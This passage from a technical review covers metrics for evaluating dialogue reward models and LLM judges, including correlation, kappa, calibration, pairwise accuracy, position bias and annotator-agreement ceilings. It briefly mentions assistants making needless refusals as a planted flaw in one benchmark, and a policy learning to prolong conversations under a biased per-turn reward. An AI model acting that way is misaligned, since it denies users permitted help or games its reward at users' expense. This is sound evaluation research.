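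Stretching those predictions to the full spread of the ratings would make them look more realistic but raise the MSE to 2.4, worse than the constant baseline's 2. In *Kling-Gupta linear regression*, Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026) prove that, for linear models in general, restoring the spread increases the squared error but leaves the correlation on the training data unchanged.

Some researchers prefer the *concordance correlation coefficient*, which lowers the Pearson correlation when the averages or spreads differ:

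$$\rho_c = \frac{2 r s_x s_y}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}.$$

Concordance is higher for the stretched predictions, at 0.40 against 0.28, even though their MSE is also higher. Pandit and Schuller prove in *The Many-to-Many Mapping* (2019) that a lower MSE does not guarantee a higher concordance. Neither measure shows which version makes the better reward, since both versions rank the responses in the same order.

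A narrow range of predictions is therefore a fault only when $s_x$ is smaller than $r s_y$. Predictor A's range is too narrow because its correlation is 1, so $s_x$ should equal $s_y$. But when transcripts leave real doubt about quality, even a well-trained model will score excellent dialogues too low and terrible ones too high.

### Scores treated as classes

Many satisfaction predictors output one of a few ratings, or just "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", instead of a continuous score. *Accuracy* is the share of items they get right. It is misleading when most items have the same rating. In the MultiWOZ test set that Abolghasemi and colleagues used, 811 items are satisfied and 40 dissatisfied. The table compares a predictor that always predicts "satisfied" with a hypothetical model that correctly labels 30 of the 40 dissatisfied items but also labels 60 satisfied items as dissatisfied.

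| Measure | Always "satisfied" | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.3% | 91.8% |
| Recall, satisfied | 100% | 92.6% |
| Recall, dissatisfied | 0% | 75% |
| Unweighted average recall | 50% | 83.8% |
| F1, dissatisfied | 0 | 0.46 |
| Macro F1 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.930 | 0.932 |

*Recall* is the share of a class that the model finds, and *precision* is the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. *F1* is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes equally, while weighted F1 weights each class by its size. Weighted F1 is almost no help here, because a model that finds most of the unhappy users scores about the same as one that finds none. *Unweighted average recall* (UAR) is the mean of the recalls of all classes. A model that always predicts the same class has a UAR of exactly 50% with two classes, or 20% on a five-point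 scale.

To address this problem, *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) uses F1 on the dissatisfied class for single turns, most of which were satisfactory. It adds accuracy only for whole dialogues, whose ratings were less concentrated. Abolghasemi and colleagues changed the test data by having GPT-4 rewrite the final system response to reverse the user's satisfaction, keeping the rewrites that human annotators confirmed. With these added, always answering "satisfied" would be right only 60% of the time. As the share of dissatisfied users rose, the performance of the specially trained predictors dropped sharply, while language models given a few examples were less affected.

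Imbalance can also develop during training. Su and colleagues found that as their restaurant guide improved, successful dialogues came to far outnumber failures, and their reward model's recall on the failures fell.

UAR treats all mistakes alike, so predicting 2 for a dialogue rated 1 costs as much as predicting 5. *Weighted kappa* takes the distance into account. In its linear version,

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{MAE}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{random}}},$$

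where the denominator is the average error after pairing predictions and target scores at random. A constant predictor scores 0, since reshuffling its predictions changes nothing. In the five-response example, B scores 0.75. A scores 0, because all its predictions round to 3 and its perfect ordering disappears.

Ultes reported UAR, linearly weighted kappa and Spearman correlation for bus-line quality labels, and added an *extended accuracy* that also accepts the neighbouring rating. His best model had a UAR of only 0.54 but an extended accuracy of 0.94. He reasoned that an error of one rating matters little to the reward. That seems optimistic, because his formula multiplies the rating by 5, so such an error changes the reward as much as five turns do, and his simulated dialogues averaged only about five to eight turns. Extended accuracy can also be very easy to satisfy, since always answering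 3 would score 99.9% on the MultiWOZ ratings.

The measures often agree, but they can conflict. *Analysis of Temporal Features for Interaction Quality Estimation* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2016) varied the number of recent turns summarised for its predictor from 1 to 20, and UAR, kappa and Spearman all peaked at nine. *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (Rojas-Barahona, 2021) reports a neural model with a higher kappa than an older predictor (0.57 against 0.53) but a lower UAR (0.35 against 0.44) and a much lower Spearman correlation (0.42 against 0.69). This comparison is loose because the older predictor's scores match those Ultes obtained with 200 calls, while Rojas-Barahona used 400.

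No measure corrects for a leak between training and test data. In Ultes's data, each item covers the call so far, so the items for turns nine and ten of the same call are nearly identical. His best model had a UAR of 0.75 and a kappa of 0.83 when he let such items fall on both sides of the split, as earlier studies had, but these fell to 0.54 and 0.65 when he kept each call entirely on one side.

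### Calibration

A reward model is *calibrated* if the dialogues it predicts at 4 really do average 4, and likewise for every other prediction. To test this, researchers sort the items into groups by predicted score and compare each group's average prediction with its average target score. If 200 dialogues have predictions averaging 4.0 and users gave them 3.4 on average, the model overrates that group by 0.6. The average gap, weighted by group size, is a common summary:

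$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\bar{x}_b-\bar{y}_b|.$$

Small groups make this figure noisy, and opposite errors cancel out in wide groups. A quick alternative is to fit a straight line that predicts the target scores from the model's scores. A calibrated model gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Predictor A gives a slope of 10 because it severely compresses the scale.

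Calibration alone does not make a predictor accurate. The constant baseline is perfectly calibrated because it predicts 3 for every item and the items' actual scores average 3. The MSE of a calibrated predictor equals $s_y^2 - s_x^2$, so among calibrated predictors, the one whose predictions vary most has the lowest MSE.

*SCRIBE* (2026), a method for training language models to use tools, applies the same idea to a judge that scores intermediate steps from 0 to 3. For each type of step, its developers calculate how often the whole task succeeded after each score. If tasks succeed about as often after a 2 as after a 3, they raise the reward for a 2.

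Papers on reward models use the word "calibration" for several different properties. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) groups scores into bad, normal and good, and tests whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Training cut the calibration error from 26.7% to 5.2%. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on users' reactions in real chats, sorted into four levels from rejection to explicit satisfaction. To test calibration, they checked whether the model is right more often when it scores one response in a pair well above the other. It is, but this doesn't show that the scores themselves are correct. Since the model's score is the expected level, they could have checked that directly by testing whether the reactions to responses scored 3 average 3. They also left out reactions they couldn't classify as positive or negative,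 so even a correct score would describe only users who made their feelings fairly clear.

### When training depends on the actual values

Several uses of a reward model depend on the size of its scores as well as their order. One is combining the score with a fixed penalty per turn. Under Ultes's formula, $5(iq-1)-T$, a ten-turn call that ends on a 5 earns 10, and a six-turn call that ends on a 1 earns −6. Predictor A would score these calls 3.4 and 3.0, giving rewards of 2 and 4. Training a policy on A's scores would therefore favor the short, bad call, even though A ranks the two calls correctly by quality.

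A shift is harmless in that formula because it adds the same amount once to every call. It matters when the system sums a score for each turn. If a reward model overrates every response by 0.5, a twenty-turn chat gains 10 points and a ten-turn chat only 5, which rewards the policy for prolonging conversations.

Scale also matters when developers add several rewards, or combine a reward with the penalty that RLHF uses to keep the policy close to its starting point. *TIGER* (2026), which trains a model to suggest research ideas suited to a particular researcher, uses a linear function with positive slope to convert its raw scores to rating units before combining them with penalties. This conversion does not change the ranking, but it changes how much each penalty counts. Human labels run from −2 to 2, and summed language-model labels run from 0 to 7, so a one-point penalty would equal a quarter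 of the human range and a seventh of the language-model range.

Thresholds depend on the predicted values themselves. A telephone service that transfers a call to a human when predicted quality drops below 2 would never transfer one if it used Predictor A. In *CogEvol* (2026), the reward for AI-generated interactive teaching pages averaged 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human ratings of the same pages averaged 0.25. That gap would remain even if the reward ranked the pages exactly as people did, and a pass mark of 0.5 would let through many pages that people considered poor.

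Comparing responses to different prompts also requires a common scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the same reward may correspond to different levels of quality for a coding question and a creative-writing prompt, so a single correction for all prompts can be right on average but wrong for both. The correction can also become outdated as the policy improves and the distribution of scores changes. To test whether scores were comparable, Peng and colleagues measured how often their model scored a response that pleased its user above one that displeased another user in a different conversation. It did so more often than conventional reward models. This supports ranking responses across conversations, but the test would give the same result if every score were doubled.

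The table lists how each measure responds to four common faults.

| Measure | Shift | Wrong scale | Wrong order | Rare large error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it | Can change a lot |
| Spearman, Kendall | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it | Registers only the change in rank |
| MSE, RMSE, $R^2$ | Detects it | Detects it | Small effect if the scores are close | Detects it strongly |
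| MAE | Detects it | Detects it | Small effect if the scores are close | Detects it weakly |
| Accuracy | Only if the class changes | Only if the class changes | Only if the class changes | Counts as one mistake |
| Accuracy within one rating | Misses a shift of one | Misses errors of one | Misses swaps of neighbours | Counts as one mistake |
| UAR | Only if the class changes | Only if the class changes | Only if the class changes | Counts more in a rare class |
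| Weighted kappa | Only if the class changes | Only if the class changes | Only if the class changes | Counts by distance |
| Calibration error | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it within a group | Mostly averages it away |

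## How are reward models that learn from comparisons scored?

Error measures need a target score for every response, but most reward models for today's assistants learn from preferences, partly because people are better at comparing responses than at scoring them. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) considered explicit scores too noisy for the subjective qualities of role-play chats, so in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* they had annotators rank five candidate replies. Each ranking yields ten pairs. Experienced annotators still found full rankings hard, so in uncertain cases several experts rechecked only the best and worst replies.

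### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to learn scores from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. For a dialogue history $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$, the probability that people prefer $A$ depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the human choice. With $y_i^+$ the preferred response in pair $i$ and $y_i^-$ the rejected one, the loss is

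$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

A pair adds 0.13 to the sum if the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

This formula uses only the differences between scores for responses to the same history, so adding a constant to all the scores for one history changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. The constant can be different for every history. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out, a single score therefore has no meaning as a probability, and a developer who wants to use it as a confidence level must calibrate it separately.

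The comparison loss doesn't make scores comparable across histories, which undermines MSE and pooled correlation. Suppose people rate two responses 1 and 2 in one history and 4 and 5 in another, and a model scores each response one point lower. The pooled Pearson correlation is 1 and the MSE is 1. Adding 10 to both scores in the first history changes the correlation to −0.89 and the MSE to 41, although the model still predicts the same preferences within each history. Real networks don't add constants at random, and their scores may be partly comparable across histories. These shifts don't affect correlations computed within each history.

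### Accuracy with two candidates and with several

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the human-preferred response higher. The unknown constants cancel out. If there are no ties, it contains the same information as Kendall's coefficient over the same pairs. With $C$ pairs in the right order and $D$ in the wrong order,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{C+D} = \frac{\tau+1}{2}.$$

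An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.5, and guessing gives 50% and 0.

In best-of-n sampling, the reward model must score the best response above all the others. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of counselling dialogues, therefore also tests reward models on lists of one good reply and four worse ones. The model succeeds only if it ranks the good reply above all four, so random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. *RMGAP* (2026) calls this measure stricter than pairwise accuracy because one ranking error fails the whole item.

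Across the 16 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, accuracy averaged 23 points lower on lists than on pairs. They conclude that pairwise tests may overestimate how well a reward model will work in practice. But some of the gap arises because guessing is less often correct on lists. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 scored 86.5% on pairs and 67.0% on lists, while DeepSeek V3.2, acting as a judge, scored 78.0% and 73.4%. If scores are rescaled so that guessing is 0% and perfect accuracy is 100%, the Llama model drops from 73% to 59%, but DeepSeek rises from 56% to 67%. The two tests also use different bad replies, so neither change can be attributed to list length alone.

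Pairwise accuracy doesn't determine list accuracy. If the Llama model's errors were independent and equally common in both tests, it would succeed on only 56% of lists ($0.865^4$). But all four comparisons in a list involve the same good reply, so a model that underrates that reply is likely to get several of them wrong, which concentrates its errors in fewer lists.

### Log loss, calibration and AUC

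Accuracy ignores how confident the model is. *Log loss*, which is the Bradley–Terry loss computed on test pairs, does not. Consider two invented models and the probability each assigns to the human choice in four pairs:

| | Cautious model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Pair 2 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Pair 3 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Pair 4 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Log loss | 0.40 | 1.16 |

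The confident model does worse than a model that always predicts 50%, which has a log loss of 0.69. Nearly all of the confident model's loss comes from its single mistake. Dividing its scores by 4.2 would turn every 99% into 75% and reduce the loss to 0.56, without changing which response it ranks first. Poor log loss can therefore come from badly scaled scores as well as from ranking responses in the wrong order.

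*BayesJudge* (2026) compares methods of predicting one person's preference between chatbot answers from another person's label and a language model's verdicts. A majority vote and MACE, a statistical model of annotator reliability, were both right 65.6% of the time, but their log losses were 9.51 and 0.86. The vote treats every prediction as certain, so each wrong prediction has infinite log loss. The reported 9.51 matches what software would produce if it replaced zero probabilities with one in a trillion. With one in a million, the loss would be half as large, so the size of the gap between the methods is a poor measure of their difference in quality.

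Preference probabilities are calibrated if they match how often people choose each response. For example, when the model gives responses a 70% chance of being preferred, people should choose them 70% of the time. If the data file always lists the preferred response first, the first response always wins, so even correct probabilities of 70% look 30 points too low when calibration is measured. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by counting every pair twice, once in each order with opposite labels.

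Like the constant baseline for ratings, a model that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated on such data, even though it can't tell the better response from the worse one. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), penalises this failure as well as poor calibration. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), new reward models for counselling had about the same calibration error as a leading general reward model but significantly better Brier scores.

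That paper also reports the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. For preference data, what the AUC measures depends on which items are compared. If all preferred responses are positives and all rejected ones are negatives, it compares scores across histories. Suppose a model scores the preferred and rejected responses 10 and 9 in one history, and 4 and 3 in another. It orders both pairs correctly, but its AUC is only 0.75 because the rejected response with a 9 scores higher than the preferred one with a 4.

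Researchers can avoid this by treating each pair, in both orders, as an item and using the score difference as the prediction. In the earlier example, this gives an AUC of 0.94 for the cautious model and 0.75 for the confident one. The scale of the scores doesn't affect this AUC, but it is higher when a model's mistakes have smaller margins than its correct choices.

### Building a preference test set

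*RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used benchmark, pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected response and covers chat, reasoning and safety. To build such a set, researchers collect prompts or dialogue histories, obtain candidate responses, label the better one and remove unsuitable pairs. Each step can make a reward model's accuracy on the set misleading.

Filtering tends to leave the clearer pairs. Ding and colleagues started with 1,000 role-play pairs. An automatic filter removed 287, and human annotators removed another 541, keeping a pair only if the chosen reply was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. This gives reliable labels but excludes pairs in which one reply is livelier and the other more faithful to the character, the kind of trade-off a reward model has to deal with during training. Very easy pairs also inflate accuracy, as the deliberately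 unhelpful responses in Landesberg's data did.

When good and bad responses come from different sources, their style can reveal which is which. In Ding and colleagues' data, the chosen replies came from novels, films and television scripts, while language models wrote the rejected ones. The researchers had a language model reword the chosen replies in a similar style without changing their meaning, and disagreement among annotators fell from 14.2% to 2.8%. Before the rewording, some annotators had misjudged human-written replies because they looked less polished.

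In *PRMB*, the chosen reply is always the counsellor's original line from the case, and the rejected one is a new reply from a language model told to be subtly harmful. Zhou and colleagues removed extremely long and short replies to make length a less useful clue. In a sample of 200 pairs, three licensed practitioners chose the intended reply 86%, 92% and 94% of the time, so the labels are mostly sound. But a reward model could still succeed partly by recognising original lines. Adding good replies from language models and bad ones from counsellors would test for this.

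Another check is to reword responses in ways that should not affect which one is better and see whether accuracy changes, as *reWordBench* (2025) does. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) counts 28 kinds of these changes, including paraphrasing and converting text to speech and back. Leading reward models lost substantial accuracy. Some fell well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the changes must have pushed their scores towards the wrong responses. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on a difficult part of the original RewardBench.

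Test pairs may also come from models unlike the policy. The policy's own responses are often closer in quality and harder to tell apart. A test can instead resemble the training data too closely. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used new human prompts instead of prompts from existing evaluations, and models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The drop may also reflect harder questions. Ding and colleagues' own reward model, RoleRM, scored 88.3% on their benchmark, against 70.6% for the best existing open-source reward model. They kept the training and test examples separate, but both came partly from the same role-play collections, and annotators used the same seven categories for both. Some of RoleRM's 18-point lead may therefore not carry over to another company's characters and annotators.

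### Position bias and ties in language-model judges

A discriminative reward model scores each response separately, so the order of the two responses cannot affect the scores. A language-model judge often reads both responses in one prompt, so their order can affect its judgment. A well-known judging prompt that Lambert reproduces instructs the judge to ignore order, length and the assistants' names, and allows it to declare a tie. Researchers check whether a judge ignores order by repeating each comparison with the responses swapped.

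*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ran this test on 1,120 pairs. The two verdicts were inconsistent in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in assistants' answers, eight judges were inconsistent in 31.4% of cases on average, and the most consistent judge in 24.4%.

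Showing a judge two identical responses is a weaker check for order bias. The judges that *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tested this way declared a tie every time, but order affected their verdicts when only one of the responses had citation-like formatting. The bias therefore depended on the content of the pair.

How researchers count inconsistent verdicts can change the reported accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of replies in both orders and is right both times on 60 pairs, wrong both times on 10 and inconsistent on 30. Its accuracy is 60% if inconsistent pairs count as failures, 75% if they count half and 86% if the researchers drop them. Ding and colleagues treated inconsistent verdicts as ties and, going by their published percentages, gave each half a point. They also had judges rate each reply separately and reported whichever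 method scored higher, which slightly favours the judges over ordinary reward models.

Length bias varies between judges too. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examined fifteen judges and found a strong preference for longer, more elaborate answers in cheap models but none in frontier models. A correction that works for one judge could therefore introduce an error in another.

### Tests on multi-turn conversations

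Most preference data contain little information about how a conversation develops. *MUSIC* (2025) describes a standard training set in which most pairs have a single turn and the multi-turn pairs differ only in the final response. The role-play and counselling benchmarks also compare replies to the same conversation history, as does *HEART* (2026). *HEART* uses 300 emotional-support dialogues, 20 of them with a resistant or distressed speaker, and compares judges' choices with people's.

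Two other benchmarks compare longer stretches of behaviour. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generated pairs of whole conversations about the same document. One conversation in each pair has a flaw in exactly one turn, such as the assistant forgetting an earlier instruction or contradicting itself. A judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) had models compare two records of how an assistant updated its memory during a very long dialogue.

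| Benchmark | Test items | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| RoleRMBench | About 430 pairs, judging by the percentages | 70.6% for an existing open-source reward model, 88.3% for RoleRM |
| PRMB | 6,948 pairs and 6,945 lists | 86.5% on pairs, 73.4% on lists |
| HEART | 1,125 comparisons | 78.7% average agreement between judges and people |
| RankJudge | 652 pairs | Rating of 1959, for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
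| MemoryRewardBench, dialogue part | 800 pairs | 68.3%, for Claude Opus 4.5 |

These results are not comparable, because the tasks and chance levels differ. *HEART*'s 78.7% is close to the 79.5% agreement between people, but agreement fell to 61.3% on pairs where the human annotators had no clear consensus. The judges tended to favour warm replies that ignored the details of the conversation when they disagreed with people. The judges also agreed with each other 85.9% of the time, more often than with people, so combining their votes would not correct many of these errors. *ESC-Judge* (2025) had pairs of support agents talk to the same simulated help-seeker and compared the whole conversations. Its judge matched human verdicts in 83% to 86% of cases, depending on the counselling skill.

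*RankJudge* rates judges and test items with a Bradley–Terry model in which each judge competes against each item. A judge wins if it gets the item completely right, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The typical item in which an assistant should have asked for clarification is rated 1525. Gemini 3.1 Pro would get it right about 92% of the time, and the lowest-rated of the 21 judges, at 762, about 1% of the time. Invented answers and needless refusals were much easier to detect.

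GPT-5.5 generated and checked the *RankJudge* conversations, and it ranked second as a judge of them. On a smaller test set generated by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 dropped to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. A judge's score on synthetic conversations may therefore be too high if it also generated them.

The dialogue part of *MemoryRewardBench* was the hardest for most of the 13 models it tested. In one group of pairs, both memory records led to the right answer, but one had skipped updates. No model reached 50% accuracy on these pairs when the assistant used the Mem0 memory system. Unreadable verdicts counted as wrong, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that the models preferred the worse record.

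There is little direct evidence on how accuracy changes with the number of turns. Zhou and colleagues report results for each of six counselling sessions. The Llama-based model's average accuracy over pairs and lists rose from 75.8% in the early sessions to 81.2% in the late ones. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on lists was 62.3% in the first session and between 58.9% and 68.5% in the last three. These results don't isolate the effect of length, because the sessions cover different stages of therapy and the models read summaries of earlier sessions instead of full transcripts.

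Logs of real use contain many short conversations. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) drew 1,000 test cases from a Chinese assistant, with an average of 4.7 preceding turns but a median of two. A reward model can score well overall on a benchmark sampled this way even if it fails in long conversations.

Individual turns are also hard to label. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, set out to measure how assistants' performance changed from turn to turn, but withdrew the analysis because clinicians' labels for single turns agreed barely more than expected by chance. Planting a known flaw, as *RankJudge* does, avoids the need for such labels, but tests only the kinds of flaw the developers thought to plant.

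## How far do unreliable human scores limit these measures?

The measures described so far treat the human score as correct. But a second person rating the same response would often give it a different score, so even a perfect reward model would have a correlation below 1 or an accuracy below 100%. Researchers can estimate the size of this gap if some items have several ratings.

### The ceiling on correlation

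The *reliability* of a set of scores is the share of their variance that does not come from measurement error. If ratings have a variance of 2 and errors account for 1.5 of it, the reliability is 0.25. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, gives a correction for error that Spearman published in 1904. Rearranged, it shows how error lowers a correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_x \, \text{rel}_y}.$$

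Here $\text{rel}_x$ is the reliability of the predictions and $\text{rel}_y$ is the reliability of the target scores. A discriminative reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so $\text{rel}_x$ is 1. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.25, a perfect predictor reaches a correlation of only 0.5, and a model whose true correlation is 0.8 reaches 0.4.

A language-model judge may score the same response differently when asked twice, which makes $\text{rel}_x$ less than 1. Correcting for this would make the judge look better than it is, because a policy trained on its scores is trained on the noise too. Schumacker notes that the correction does not improve a measure's predictive power.

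The usual way to estimate reliability is to split each item's raters into two random halves and correlate the halves' averages. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) does this for ratings of how safe street images look, with an average of 7.4 ratings per image. The halves correlated at 0.356. Since each half has only half the raters, this understates the reliability of the full average, and the Spearman–Brown formula corrects for it:

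$$\text{rel}_k = \frac{k\,\text{rel}_1}{1+(k-1)\,\text{rel}_1}.$$

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability after multiplying the number of raters by $k$. Doubling the number of raters gives a reliability of 0.525 for the full set, so the ceiling on correlation is about 0.72. The model being tested reached 0.26, little more than a third of that, so noisy ratings explain only part of its poor result.

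The same formula shows how much extra raters help. If one rating has a reliability of 0.25, the average of three has 0.5 and the average of nine has 0.75. The ceiling rises from 0.5 to 0.71 and then to 0.87.

Many datasets have more ratings for some items than for others, and raters disagree more about some items. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives a ceiling that allows for both:

$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{1-\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2/m_i}{\text{Var}(\bar{y})}},$$

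where item $i$ has $m_i$ ratings with standard deviation $s_i$, and $\text{Var}(\bar{y})$ is the variance of the items' average ratings. The square of this ceiling should equal the correlation between two independent rounds of rating. Cumlin simulated two rounds by splitting the raters of four datasets. For one set of speech clips the predicted correlation was 0.798 and the actual one 0.801; the worst match was 0.258 against 0.297.

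The ceiling on a model's correlation with one rater's scores is higher than the correlation between two raters, though the two are sometimes confused. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.25, two raters correlate at 0.25, but a perfect predictor correlates with either of them at 0.5, because only the rater's scores are noisy. A model can therefore agree with people better than they agree with each other and still be far from perfect. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) gives an example from language testing, where the average fluency score from 80 raters had a reliability of 0.979. That puts the ceiling at 0.99, but one trained rater's correlation with the average was only 0.62.

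Reliability, like correlation, depends on how much quality varies in the test. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), human raters agreed on the vast majority of sessions, but a chance-corrected reliability statistic was close to zero on qualities where nearly every session got top marks. Reliability can also be low within a single dialogue context. If rating errors have a variance of 1, ratings are 80% reliable over a test whose true scores have a variance of 4, but only 20% reliable among similar replies whose true scores have a variance of 0.25.

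### Error or difference of taste

These formulas count all disagreement between raters as error, even when it reflects real differences in taste. Suppose half of a chatbot's users rate a joking reply 5 and the other half rate it 1, while everyone rates a plain reply 3. Both replies average 3, and collecting more ratings only makes those averages more precise. A reward model trained on the averages would learn to score the two replies equally, although every user prefers one to the other.

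People can give inconsistent scores even when they repeat the same comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one of which used stored information about them. Ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but stable differences in taste between people cannot explain these changes.

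Some disagreement persists even when the labelling is careful. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the best labelling procedure matched the original human labels on 93% of objective preferences but only 84% of potentially controversial ones, and the paper questions whether one reward model can represent everyone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant trained with RLHF. It similarly suggests giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group.

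### The ceiling on pairwise accuracy

Suppose that two annotators each choose the better response with probability $p$ and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$A = p^2+(1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

If two annotators independently choose the better response with the same probability $p$, and they agree on 73% of pairs, $p$ is 0.84. A reward model that always chose the better response would match one annotator's labels only 84% of the time. A model that chose it 90% of the time, with errors independent of the annotator's, would have a measured accuracy of 77%.

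This assumes that all pairs are equally hard. At the other extreme, everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and chooses at random on the remaining 54%. Annotators would again agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), but the best possible model would match a single label only 73% of the time. With other mixtures of easy and hard pairs, the ceiling is between 73% and 84%.

Majority votes help show which extreme is closer to the truth, because they should correct many errors if annotators make independent mistakes but none if the disagreements are coin tosses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that labelers agreed with researchers on 72% of comparisons, and that taking the majority choice of three labelers raised this to 77%. If all comparisons were equally difficult, agreement should rise to about 78%. The result therefore favours the higher ceiling, although the agreement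 rates have margins of error of a few points.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound for models. Its model scored 65.7%, and the paper attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. This interpretation is correct only if the experts choose at random on some pairs and always agree on the rest. If all pairs were equally hard, the ceiling would be 83% and the model would have much more room to improve.

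### How often annotators agree

The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which the paper rounds to the often-quoted "about 73%". A separate group of labelers agreed more often, 77.3% of the time, even though they had not passed the screening test. The reward model predicted the choices of labelers in its training data with 72.4% accuracy, so it matched a labeler about as often as another labeler did. Its accuracy was 69.6% for labelers it had not been trained on. Most comparisons had only one label because of cost.

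Those labelers compared the output of much weaker language models, but recent agreement rates are no higher. *TripScore* (2025) reports 71.7% agreement on travel plans, with three possible labels instead of two. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators judged which of two dialogues the user would find more satisfying and agreed on 65.1% of the pairs that neither called a tie.

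| Study | What people judged | Agreement | Ceiling if all items are equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Summaries | 72% | 83% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Assistant responses | 72.6% | 84% |
| *TripScore* | Travel plans | 71.7% | 84% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Research reports | 71.4% | 83% |
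| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Task-oriented dialogues | 65.1% | 77% |

In the task-oriented study, two language-model judges agreed with the annotators 76.3% of the time on average, excluding ties. This is 11 points higher than the annotators' agreement with each other and close to the 77% ceiling. The judges may have predicted the majority view very well, but the study had only 175 pairs, so the ceiling is uncertain by several points.

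Published agreement can also be high because researchers have removed the disagreements. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons. They collected three to five annotations for each comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if those three were still far apart. The kappa applies only to the labels they kept, and a new annotator would probably agree with those labels less often.

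### Experts, users and paid subjects

Choosing more consistent raters may change what the score measures. *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013) compared user and expert ratings of 128 laboratory calls to a bus information system. The 38 users rated the system throughout their calls, and experts later rated the recordings on the same five-point scale. The difference between the users' and experts' ratings was statistically significant, with a Spearman correlation of 0.66 and a weighted kappa of 0.5. All calls began with a rating of 5, so some of the agreement was automatic.

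Ultes and colleagues then trained five kinds of classifier on each set of ratings and tested them on the users' ratings. Those trained on expert ratings had a UAR of 0.34 or 0.35, compared with 0.36 to 0.50 for those trained on user ratings. Their Spearman correlations were closer, at 0.55 to 0.60 for expert ratings and 0.48 to 0.61 for user ratings. Expert ratings were therefore about as good for learning which moments users liked more, but worse for predicting the exact rating. The training and test data included turns from the same calls, which may have inflated all these results.

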